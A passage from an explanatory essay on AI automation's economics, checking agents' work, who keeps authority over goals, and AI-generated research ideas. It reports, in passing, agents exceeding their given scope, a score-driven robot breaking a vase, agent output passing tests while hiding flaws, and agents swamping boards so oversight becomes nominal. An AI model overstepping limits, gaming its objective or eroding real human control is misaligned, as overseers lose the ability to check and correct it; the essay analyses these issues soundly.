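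Restrepo calls a type of work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot grow indefinitely without either an ever larger amount of that work or an unlimited rise in its value. Work is "supplementary" if growth can continue while both its amount and its value stay bounded. As illustrations, he suggests that bottlenecks may include energy, science, logistics and decision making, and that supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality and judging court cases. In his model, machines eventually do the bottleneck work. If decision making is a bottleneck, that includes work many people expect to be the last left to humans. Judging may stay with humans, but only because it is supplementary and the economy can grow without more judges.

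The argument that all bottlenecks become automated starts by supposing that people kept one to themselves. Machines would produce more and more of everything else, while the human part stayed roughly fixed and held back growth. Moving some compute to that part would then be worth more than adding it anywhere else, so that part would be automated too. Restrepo argues that this is consistent with comparative advantage, which seems to imply that people and machines would each specialise. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, it may produce both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

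People can keep doing bottleneck work alongside machines, but their pay depends on the compute they save. Suppose replacing an hour of an engineer's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit can produce $2 of output, so her hour is worth $100. With 100 such engineers and 5,000 units of compute, hourly output is $20,000, and the engineers earn half of it. When compute grows to 95,000 units, hourly output is $200,000. Each engineer still earns $100 an hour, but the engineers' share of output has fallen to 5 per cent, and it continues to fall towards zero as compute grows.

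This ceiling also applies to wages for supplementary work. If a hotel receptionist earned more than the cost of the compute needed to replace her, the hotel would replace her. She keeps her job because she earns less, like the cleaners who cost less than laundry-folding robots.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the wider economy must offer them at least as much. But his baseline is an economy with no computing at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo's argument can also fail if production needs scarce land or minerals, because the AI-free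 zone would have to compete for them.

The path to this end state depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, wages adjust gradually as machines take over one task after another. When the constraint is algorithms, people with the last skill that machines lack earn a premium until someone finds the missing algorithm, and then their pay drops at once. Thompson and colleagues add that the end state could be far off, because growth in compute may slow. They cite an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, human labour will remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

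Thompson and colleagues also object that some acts count only if a person performs them. Restrepo assumes that a machine can make up for lacking the "human touch" by using extra compute. They reply that no amount of compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement. A vote by the utility's board is a similar case. But Thompson and colleagues also show that the economy could grow indefinitely with only some tasks automated, so the board could keep its vote forever without making human work any more important to growth.

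### Cheap to do, costly to check

In Restrepo's model, an AI system needs no human guidance, and whatever it finishes counts as output. Catalini and colleagues dispute this and argue that people will still be needed. In their model, an agent's work adds to productive capacity only if a person can afford to check it. The rest uses up resources while looking useful, like a program that passes every test but contains a security flaw.

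They give each task two costs. The cost to automate is i/K, where i is the task's difficulty and K stands for compute and the stock of usable knowledge. The cost to verify is w × t/S, where w is the wage, t is the time before a mistake shows itself, and S is the checker's accumulated experience. A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and has someone check the result when checking costs less than a budget B. The two limits divide work into four zones, illustrated here with tasks at the utility:

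| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: summarising repair logs | Runaway Risk Zone: drafting a ten-year replacement plan |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing an unusual valve | Pure Tacit Zone: keeping two rival districts on speaking terms |

Suppose the wage is 100, the budget is 80 and the checker's experience is 4, in arbitrary units. Checking a new pump setting, with a delay of 3, costs 100 × 3/4 = 75, which is within the budget. Checking the ten-year plan, with a delay of 400, costs 10,000. The plan may be easy for an agent to write but impossible for anyone to check in time, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to use such work unchecked. On this account, being hard to verify doesn't protect a role from automation, and long-range planning could be among the first roles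 to pass to agents without real oversight.

But a human planner's ten-year plan also takes ten years to prove right or wrong. In the model, only agents' work has to pass a check, so the model overstates the case for keeping the human planner unless people's mistakes are smaller, easier to spot or easier to hold someone responsible for.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose 40 per cent of tasks meet both conditions (the Safe Industrial Zone), 30 per cent can be done cheaply by agents but not affordably checked (the Runaway Risk Zone), 10 per cent can be affordably checked but not done cheaply by agents (the Human Artisan Zone), and 20 per cent meet neither condition (the Pure Tacit Zone). The gap is then 70 minus 50, or 20 points. Yet 30 per cent of tasks are open to unchecked automation, because the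 gap also subtracts the tasks in the Human Artisan Zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the gap as a rough gauge of the danger.

They call the arrangement with a human in the loop unstable, for two reasons. The first is the "missing junior loop". People learn to check work partly by doing it, and agents take over the routine work that juniors learn from. In the core model, experience settles at a level equal to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. With 0.4 of their time on routine work, no simulated practice and a fading rate of 0.1, experience settles at 4. If agents reduce the share of time spent on routine work to 0.3, experience settles at 3, and checking the pump setting costs 100 instead of 75. That exceeds the budget of 80, so the setting moves into the Runaway Risk Zone even though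 the agent has not changed. Spending 0.1 of people's time on simulated practice would restore the old level of experience. Data on the employment of young workers are relevant to whether this is already happening.

The second reason is the "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections train the agents that will replace them. The Toronto economists, who described the same process, thought workers might sabotage it. Catalini and colleagues think that experts as a group would gain by withholding what they know, but that each has a reason to sell it before a competitor does. Selling seems more likely than sabotage where many people share the same expertise, and less likely where only a few do.

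### What the verification model assumes

Some of these conclusions follow from the equations. As compute grows, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply rises to 100 per cent. The share that agents do with affordable checking can never exceed the share that people can check. If routine work shrinks and nothing else gives people practice, they have less experience and checking becomes more expensive.

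Other steps are assumptions, above all that human time and experience will continue to limit verification. The cost formula builds this in by including the checker's wage and experience but not compute. In a fuller version of the model, Catalini and colleagues let AI do the checking, and its cost then falls towards zero as compute grows, which closes the gap in the model. They argue that the gap only appears to close, because an AI checker shares the blind spots of the agent it checks. They represent this with a penalty much greater than 1, but assume its size rather than estimate it. Kohli's finding that AI judges largely duplicate one another suggests that some penalty is realistic, but gives little idea of how large it would be for a checker with a different design or access to outside evidence.

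Once a machine can measure a check, such as whether a program passes a test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution. Human verification is whatever checking remains, so it is true almost by definition that people do it. How much of it there will be is an open question. Records of the time people spend reviewing agents' work can show the amount today, but not whether it will last.

The core model also assumes that human routine work shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as agents improve, and it derives the effect of losing junior work from that assumption. It holds the wage and the checking budget fixed, but law can change the budget. If a firm had to pay for all the harm its unchecked agents caused, it would be willing to spend more on checking, and more tasks would move into the Safe Industrial Zone. A separate remark adds the codifier's curse, the loss of expert advantage, as a plausible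 extension of the core model, which treats the growth of K as given.

### Whether anyone chooses the direction

All these models largely take improvement in automation as given. Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Arvind Narayanan object to this assumption in an October 2026 essay. They argue that AI, like any technology, can develop in different directions, and that developers now put too much effort into replacing people and too little into helping them. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science. If they are right, whether people keep a role depends partly on what developers decide to build.

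Unger and Narayanan are particularly critical of the usual "human in the loop" arrangement, in which a person gives an instruction and then waits for the result. Catalini and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement, which they call a "sandwich", where people state the intent, machines carry it out, and people verify the result. Unger and Narayanan would prefer people to steer the work throughout. They propose "white box" agents that reveal their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, and that are fast enough for a person to work with them without losing concentration. They imagine coding agents trained to produce, instead of source code, finished programs that nobody could read. Engineers could only accept or reject these programs, and the agents would replace them rather than extend their abilities.

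White-box agents would also change the numbers in the verification model. Someone who can see which soil data a plan relies on may find a mistake in an afternoon rather than when the pipes burst. Catalini and colleagues also recommend such tools and write that the frontier of automation reflects institutional choices. Their disagreement with Unger and Narayanan is therefore smaller than it first appears, and has more to do with how strongly the market pushes against white-box agents.

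Imas and his co-author's argument about the last task implies that a firm has a strong incentive to buy an agent that eliminates a worker's entire wage over one that makes the worker better. A firm that declines may lose customers to one that doesn't, so firms can't really make this choice independently. Collaborative tools may even speed up replacement. White-box agents need step-by-step records of how people work, and Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records to automate the same jobs. An engineer who steers an agent all day would produce even more of these records, another instance of the codifier's curse.

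Steering also has to improve the result. A more readable chess program would not make a human partner useful again if the person had nothing to contribute. Unger and Narayanan call their research directions tentative, and their claim that redesigned agents could help people concentrate better than before is a hypothesis. They report that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at full automation. This would be stronger evidence that collaboration is a lasting alternative if the businesses kept using it after the agents improved.

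## Arguments about who may set goals and weigh values

In economic models, a human decision is worth what it adds to output, so a machine should take over the decision once the machine would add more. Many people think goals and values are different because a goal belongs to the people whose lives or money it concerns, even if they set it badly. This is a claim about authority, so no benchmark can settle it. But people can keep the right to set a goal while something else determines most of what the goal means in practice.

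### Filling the gaps in a goal

No instruction covers every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give an AI system with contracts. An ideal contract would state what each side owes in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't check some of the things that matter. A buyer who orders 100 pounds of peas for Tuesday doesn't expect to pay for rotten ones, though the contract never mentions rot. Sometimes people leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

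One of their examples is a robot that earns a score for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't lower the score. A human mover paid by the box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage and that other people would blame her. Law and custom fill the gaps in her contract and adapt it to circumstances. For example, few people would mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgent equipment for trauma patients, unless the patients believed the vase was sacred.

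Goal setting continues after someone has given an agent an instruction. An agent told to cut a water utility's outage hours will soon need to know whether a planned shut-off for repairs counts as an outage, and whoever decides this sets part of the goal. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their agents had gone beyond the scope people had given them.

Dropping a target can be better than adding more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which gives them a reason to sell customers repairs they don't need. The owner may do better to stop paying per repair, even though repairs are easier to measure than honest diagnosis. A utility that rewards its agent for closing repair tickets runs the same risk.

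None of this shows that a person has to fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn, as the human mover does. Agents based on language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they can often guess implied terms that the box-moving robot could not. The economics of contracts doesn't reserve control for people either, since control should go to whichever side's unwritten decisions matter more to their joint profit. Sometimes the best arrangement is to sell the firm to the agent. The equivalent for an AI system would be to make its objective everything its owner values, instead of a score for one task.

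### Keeping the right and losing the decision

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). In its model, a principal and a subordinate each try to learn what the available projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his favourite, and the principal accepts it because choosing blindly could be much worse. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e.

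Suppose the utility's board has a 0.8 chance of learning enough about a project to make its own choice (E), and its human planner has a 0.5 chance (e). The planner's choice prevails with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The utility then replaces the planner with an agent whose e is 0.9. The agent sends the board far more proposals than it can study, and E falls to 0.2. The agent's choice then prevails with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The board makes its own choice 20 per cent of the time, although its legal powers haven't changed. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither side knows enough and nothing happens.

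How much this matters to the board depends on how closely the agent's aims match the board's. Suppose the board's favourite project is worth 100 to it, and the agent's favourite is worth 95 to the board on average. The board then expects 80 + 0.10 × 95 = 89.5 in the first case and 20 + 0.72 × 95 = 88.4 in the second, so it loses only 1.1 and saves a lot of reading. If the agent's favourite is worth only 50 to the board, the expected values are 85 and 56, a loss of 29.

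In the same model, a board gains little by studying the proposals of a capable agent that seems to share its aims, so it might stop reading them. Each extra percentage point of E replaces some of the agent's choices with the board's own. If the agent's e is 0.9 and its favourite is worth 95, that point adds only about 0.15 to the expected value, compared with 0.55 if the favourite is worth 50. But the board has to study some proposals to learn whether the agent's favourites are worth 95 or 50.

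Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency lead principals to accept proposals they haven't examined. They find that some overload is useful in a firm, because an overloaded boss interferes less, which encourages her staff to look for good projects. This benefit largely disappears with an AI agent that searches just as hard however often people overrule it, so a board would leave such an agent alone only to save its own time.

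*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific research. An agent that controls which hypotheses and evidence people see can shape a decision without having the final say. Human approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks, and overrule the recommendation. Explanations and confidence scores don't guarantee this, and have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together.

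### Giving the last word to a person or a machine

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to an employer who can let either an employee or an AI system make the final decision. The employee has her own favourite projects. The AI system sometimes fails to learn what the projects are worth, but when it succeeds it always picks the employer's favourite. But the employee has less reason to investigate if the AI system will usually decide, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel".

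For example, suppose an engineer working alone identifies her favourite project 80 per cent of the time, and an AI system identifies the utility's favourite half the time. The utility's favourite is worth 100 to the utility but only half as much to the engineer as her own. If the cost of her effort rises with its square, the model predicts that her success rate falls to 60 per cent when she works with the system and has the last word, and to 40 per cent when the system has it. The utility's expected gain then depends on what her favourite is worth to the utility:

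| Value of the engineer's favourite to the utility | Engineer alone | With AI, engineer has the last word | With AI, AI has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| 60 | 48 | 56 | 62 |

The utility should leave the final decision to an engineer who serves its aims well, but not to one who often favours her own. In the first row, the AI system adds nothing even when the engineer keeps control, because her reduced effort cancels out its help. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sometimes prefer a less reliable system than the best one available, so that people keep putting in effort. If a perfect system existed, the employer would give it the decision.

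However, the machine in this model decides only how to reach the employer's existing goals. The model supports giving the machine authority only over means, and only if it picks what the employer prefers.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, questions how far companies can control the values that commercial language models apply to decisions. A company that buys access to a model can change its instructions but not the vendor's training, which gives the model values such as honesty and harm avoidance. Park gave models twenty business scenarios with two options each and tested whether a change in context could reverse their recommendations. The models were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before this training and one from after it. The trained Llama was much less able to change its advice, even when the context gave a legitimate reason, and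 the commercial models were at least as rigid. When the models ranked groups with a stake in a decision, training changed which groups ranked higher but did not make the ranking neutral.

Some of this rigidity is intentional, since the same training stops a model from recommending harmful actions. The evidence on the commercial models is indirect, because Llama was the only model Park could compare before and after training. But if a utility's AI adviser favoured lower bills over relief for Hillside whatever the board told it, the board would have taken on its supplier's value judgment and would still be accountable for the result. A utility that controlled the training of its own model could avoid this, but Park's study doesn't cover such cases.

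### Choosing what people would choose on reflection

A better-informed machine might serve people's values more faithfully than they do. If it could work out what they would want after careful thought, respect for their values would seem to be a reason to let it choose.

Much of this argument rests on *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the fact that people make mistakes and also want different things. Respecting every choice leaves the mistakes uncorrected, but enrolling everyone in a pension by default overlooks people with different needs, such as someone about to lose their home, who may need to save less. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to bring people's choices closer to the ones they would make if they had carefully considered all the information they could get at the time. They call such a choice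 a "reflective equilibrium", a term borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. The definition depends on which choice a person reaches and not on how she reaches it, so software can do much of the reflecting.

Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme that offered employees a meeting with a financial consultant, has been proposed as a model for software that advises people. Of 315 employees, 286 accepted the offer. Among those who met the consultant, 28 per cent raised their contributions at once, 56 per cent chose to do so at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent chose no increase. A single default would have served many of them badly. Software could give this kind of advice to far more people and predict some of what they need to know, such as their risk of losing a job.

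Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to be "thought partners" that leave the decision to the person. But because their standard concerns only the outcome, someone could use it to defend letting the algorithm decide. Suppose a resident choosing between water tariffs picks the one she would want on reflection seven times in ten, and software predicts it correctly nine times in ten. She would get the tariff she would want more often if the software chose, so to object to that, she needs a reason other than accuracy.

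It would be hard to establish that the software was right nine times in ten. Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing it by showing a random sample of users new arguments and framings, on the assumption that people who have made a considered choice will stick to it. They call the test imperfect, and a stubborn person would also pass it. Software that learns from people's behaviour may also learn their mistakes, and theories of those mistakes are still too imprecise to correct for them. Better research could reduce all these difficulties, so they don't establish that people have a right to decide.

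Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers whether designers should build values into an algorithm at all, comparing training a system on particular values with training it to predict accurately and applying values afterwards. Suppose a utility wastes $20,000 if it replaces a sound pipe, and a pipe that it leaves in place costs $80,000 if it bursts. The utility should replace any pipe whose chance of bursting is at least 20/(20 + 80), or 20 per cent. If the board later values the harm from a burst at $180,000, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If the system reports plain probabilities, the utility only has to change the threshold. But training on the old costs does little to make a system distinguish a 4 per cent risk from a 14 per cent risk, since both are below the old threshold, and the system might score both at 9 per cent. The utility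 would then fail to replace the second pipe when it should.

Gans proves that if building values into a system reduces what it learns, keeping predictions and values separate is at least as good for any later goal. He notes that designers have to check this condition for some common training methods. His result gives people a practical reason to keep their values out of the system, since values change. But the result depends on people applying their values correctly to the predictions. If they misjudge probabilities or can't handle that much information, a system with the values built in may serve them better. A claim that people have a right to weigh values themselves would have to hold even in that case.

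### Whether a prediction can replace consent

A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because even an accurate prediction of consent does not give the surgeon permission to operate. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) applies the same principle to agents. Neither evidence for an action nor a model's certainty about a decision is enough to give a system permission to act. The paper recommends granting permission for particular decisions and actions instead of relying on a single "human in the loop" setting for everything.

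This reply is most convincing for private goals, such as what happens to someone's body or savings. Yet people can consent in advance to many decisions at once. A woman who tells an agent to manage her savings as she would on reflection has authorised thousands of choices she will never see. If she understood the arrangement and can end it, the agent isn't overriding her. Consent then requires much less of her than setting every goal. She has to authorise the agent at the start, have a working way to withdraw, and know roughly what it is doing. Ludwig and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't realise she is saving more may borrow to cover the shortfall.

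In companies, authority depends on rules about who may commit the firm's money. Owners can use those rules to give an agent wide powers, as far as the law allows, so the argument from consent supports the owners' right to delegate more than it supports any manager's role. The argument is weakest for public goals. Residents who voted against a public utility's board still have to pay the bills it sets, so the board's authority can't depend on each resident's consent to each decision.

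### Values that people form by choosing

Predicting someone's considered choice assumes that the choice already exists. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a mother choosing a school for her child. She has several aims, may not fully understand her own preferences, and may need help reasoning through them. If the reasoning creates some of those preferences, part of D* didn't exist before she started reasoning.

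Suppose someone choosing a school would pick a small local one if the conversation began with friendships, and a larger one with better science teaching if it began with careers. Suppose too that she would defend either choice against every new argument, so both pass the stability test. Software that picks the opening question then determines which school she chooses, and more accurate prediction can't settle which question should come first.

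Boards and electorates can be in the same position. A utility board that has never had to compare two districts may discover what it thinks only while arguing about Hillside. The argument is weak where values are already settled, as when a company's owners want only profit or a householder wants the cheaper of two identical taps. It also allows for help, so a thought partner could help the mother see both lines of reasoning, as long as she does some of the reasoning herself. The test that Ludwig and colleagues propose could help show how often people's considered choices depend on how they reached them, if researchers varied the order of the conversation as well as the framing.

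### Groups without a single preference

Prediction faces a different problem when a goal belongs to a group. Suppose three board members rank three aims for the utility:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Fewer outages | Lower bills | Cleaner rivers |
| Member 2 | Lower bills | Cleaner rivers | Fewer outages |
| Member 3 | Cleaner rivers | Fewer outages | Lower bills |

Two of the board's three members prefer fewer outages to lower bills, two prefer lower bills to cleaner rivers, and two prefer cleaner rivers to fewer outages. Whichever aim the board adopts, a majority would prefer a different one. Even an agent with perfect information about each member's considered ranking couldn't determine what the board wants without a rule for combining the rankings, and choosing that rule is a value judgment.

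Drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that no coherent measure of social welfare can come from individuals' assessments of their own welfare alone. People also have to judge collectively which values to pursue, and the result will inevitably conflict with somebody's values.

This argument applies to public goals and to companies whose owners or stakeholders disagree, but not to one person's private goals. It doesn't show that people must make each decision, because an agent could apply a rule that people had adopted. If the three members agreed to vote first between outages and bills, and then between the winner and rivers, the agent could work out that rivers would win. A different order of votes would make another aim win, so the members would have good reason to keep control of the order. Human boards have no better way than an agent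 to find a single preference in a divided public, but they have a mandate from an accepted procedure, and the public can withdraw it.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that an AI system's values must come from collective human choices. It would let AI decide low-risk matters alone, require human supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people where risks are high. This scheme depends on someone judging which risks are high. A board member might consider a three-day outage a moderate risk, while a dialysis patient might consider it a high one. An agent that sorted cases by risk would settle part of that disagreement before anyone voted.

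### Answering for the result

When a decision does harm, people expect someone to answer for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns to behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could predict or control, so blaming any of them seems unfair. Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that if the approval is only ceremonial, the person may take the blame for outcomes they couldn't meaningfully control.

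The law can hold people liable for decisions they didn't make. Aghion and Tirole describe the view that a principal who has the power to intervene should be liable for harm that a subordinate causes but can't pay for. An AI agent has no money of its own, so on this view the utility would pay. They also describe a newer view, that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, because they then have more real control. Applied to AI, this would make a director overseeing five hundred agents less liable than one overseeing five, which could give companies a perverse incentive to have each director oversee more agents less closely.

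Responsibility for corporate goals requires that someone pay for harm and have a reason to prevent it. A company could meet both conditions while an agent set most of its targets. The argument from responsibility is even weaker for private goals, because a person who lets an agent manage her savings bears most of the losses herself.

The case for human responsibility is strongest for public goals, because residents can demand reasons as well as compensation. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that rule by algorithm, which he called "algocracy", threatens the legitimacy of public decisions when people can't understand how they are made or take part in making them, even if the results are good. This objection is weaker if people can inspect and challenge the procedure, and some human committees are no easier to understand than an algorithm. Elections also let residents remove people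 who chose badly, which a transparent algorithm does not. But this works only if those people had real authority, because voting out a board that merely accepted its agent's proposals would not change the proposals.

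## Experiments on generating and choosing research ideas

A board that picks from its agent's proposals relies on the agent to produce good ones and on its own ability to recognise them. Most tests of these two abilities come from science, where people can try an idea and see whether it works.

### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University asked experts to rate research ideas in natural language processing without telling them whether a researcher or a language model had written each one. The experts rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel and gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

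A proposal can look novel and still fail when someone tries it, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each researcher was randomly assigned one idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen got an idea from a human expert and 24 got one from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being told which. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but had to keep the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

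| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the human ideas lost 0.63. Researchers were assigned ideas at random, so they can't have produced this result by picking the more promising human ones. Careless work on the AI ideas is also unlikely to explain it, since reviewers gave both groups the same score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

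The AI ideas lost their lead, but the human ideas' higher final scores may be due to chance. The difference isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and agents now use much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can propose today. The study also produced evidence, less dated than the scores, that experienced researchers also find it hard to pick the best ideas from a few pages of text. Experts who read only the proposals preferred the AI ideas, but Si and colleagues found that scores before execution were mostly a weak guide to scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that most excited readers as proposals tended to excite reviewers less once someone had carried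 them out.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, offer an explanation. Researchers revise their ideas when experiments or other papers give them reason to, so the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with. One project aimed to turn tables into sentences after training on only a few hundred examples. The first results showed that a system could learn from so few examples to copy words from the table but not to write fluently, so the researchers kept the copying part and replaced the other part with a language model that already wrote well. A reader who sees only the final proposal can't tell which parts have survived a test like this. In a blind comparison of 26 pairs, a judge reading only the text preferred, in ten cases, an untested rewrite to the version the researchers had carried out. Letting the judge search the literature didn't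 prevent such mistakes.

### How varied the ideas are

An idea can be good even if its source produces many others like it. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the variety of human and model ideas. They extracted the central idea from each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted every idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed, using seven categories for each.

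A need to connect separate lines of work prompted 12.1 per cent of the human ideas, compared with 47 to 64 per cent of the models' ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5.1 per cent of the human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the models' ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan also used normalised entropy to measure how widely the ideas were spread. It is 1 when ideas fall evenly into all seven categories and 0 when they all fall into one. For the kinds of research gap that prompted the ideas, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

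Some of this difference may come from the set-up. The models were prompted to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human figure also pools thousands of research teams, and one scientist who wrote a thousand proposals might repeat herself too. The human ideas had already been through experiments and peer review, while each model had a single attempt. Although the models' ideas covered a narrower range, the sorting model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific about the problem than those in the published papers.

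If the gap is real, it affects who is worth employing. When the "bicycles" formula includes an agent with its own judgment, a person adds to the agent's output only by noticing what it misses. In the human papers, researchers more often set out to explain something, measure it or find out how it fails. A researcher who does this could be worth including beside an agent that mostly combines existing work, even if the agent has more good ideas.

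### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In May 2026 Nature published papers on two systems whose hypotheses people had tested in laboratories. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Gemini-based system. A scientist writes a research goal and any constraints. Several agents then propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them in a tournament and rewrite the better ones.

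In the first test, people chose the disease, acute myeloid leukaemia, and supplied a list of approved drugs from which the system could propose treatments. Oncologists read its 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five for laboratory testing, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells. The other 25 were not tested, so it is unknown whether the oncologists' selection improved on the system's ranking. One of the three successes, binimetinib, had done little for patients in an earlier trial, though Co-Scientist proposed using it at a different stage of treatment.

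The team then asked for drugs with no previous evidence against this leukaemia and gave the system no feedback from experts. Experts chose the top three suggestions, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at a small fraction of the dose that affected non-leukaemia cells. But inhibiting two other leukaemia lines took roughly five and ten times the dose that affected non-leukaemia cells, so a dose that worked on them would probably harm other cells first.

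A study of liver scarring included a small comparison between drugs suggested by Co-Scientist and drugs chosen by a scientist. According to PsyPost, the researchers gave Co-Scientist a single prompt about chemical changes that affect how genes work. Gottweis and colleagues report that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, and that drugs for two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that Gary Peltz, the geneticist who led the work, also tested two drugs of his own choosing, and neither helped. He had picked them because they appeared prominently in the literature on liver scarring. With only five drugs, the result provides little evidence about whose judgment is better. If two of the five work and which two is random, there is a 30% chance that both will be among the system's three candidates.

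In the third test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements that carry antibiotic resistance had spread across so many species of bacteria. They had already found the answer but hadn't published it. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs: the elements attach to the tails of different viruses, which carry them into new hosts. The Greek news site Dnews contrasts this with the nearly ten years the scientists had spent on the problem. But the scientists also had to run the experiments that confirmed the answer, and they gave the system a question they knew had an answer.

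Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary models for eleven research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Ranking at random would give an average of 2.5.

The other system, Robin, took over more of the steps. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the non-profit FutureHouse used it to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear waste. It assessed candidate drugs, and people tested ten of them in the laboratory. Robin analysed the results, found one compound that worked, and proposed an experiment to find out why. People ran that experiment, and Robin identified a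 gene that had become more active. It then suggested more drugs. People tested these, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors already prescribe for another eye disease.

People chose the disease and designed the workflow that set when the agents would read, propose and analyse, although Rodriques and colleagues call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". An error in Robin's analysis would have misdirected the next round, but Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed its conclusions. Nature Asia reports that Robin used o4-mini and Claude 3.7, both models from 2025, so its achievement is more impressive for how early it came than for how difficult it was.

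Accounts differ on how inventive the hypotheses were. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes them as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". FutureHouse's team told The Scientist, for *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that people would have found it very hard to reach the idea without the agents, but that it wasn't yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by the program AlphaGo against a champion of the board game Go. Critics online called the idea obvious in retrospect. A straightforward hypothesis can still help patients, but it is weaker evidence that a system can find ideas specialists would miss.

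A system can also revise an objective that people gave it. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*, a 2026 review, mentions SAGA, a system that changes its goal when intermediate results suggest that the original was unproductive. If the new goal is a better way to reach the same end, such as targeting a different chemical property in a search for a medicine, the change resembles an agent choosing a subgoal. Deciding to work on a different disease would change the end itself.

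### Agents with a score to improve

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the whole research problem of how a weak model could best train a stronger one. This stands in for a future problem, how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

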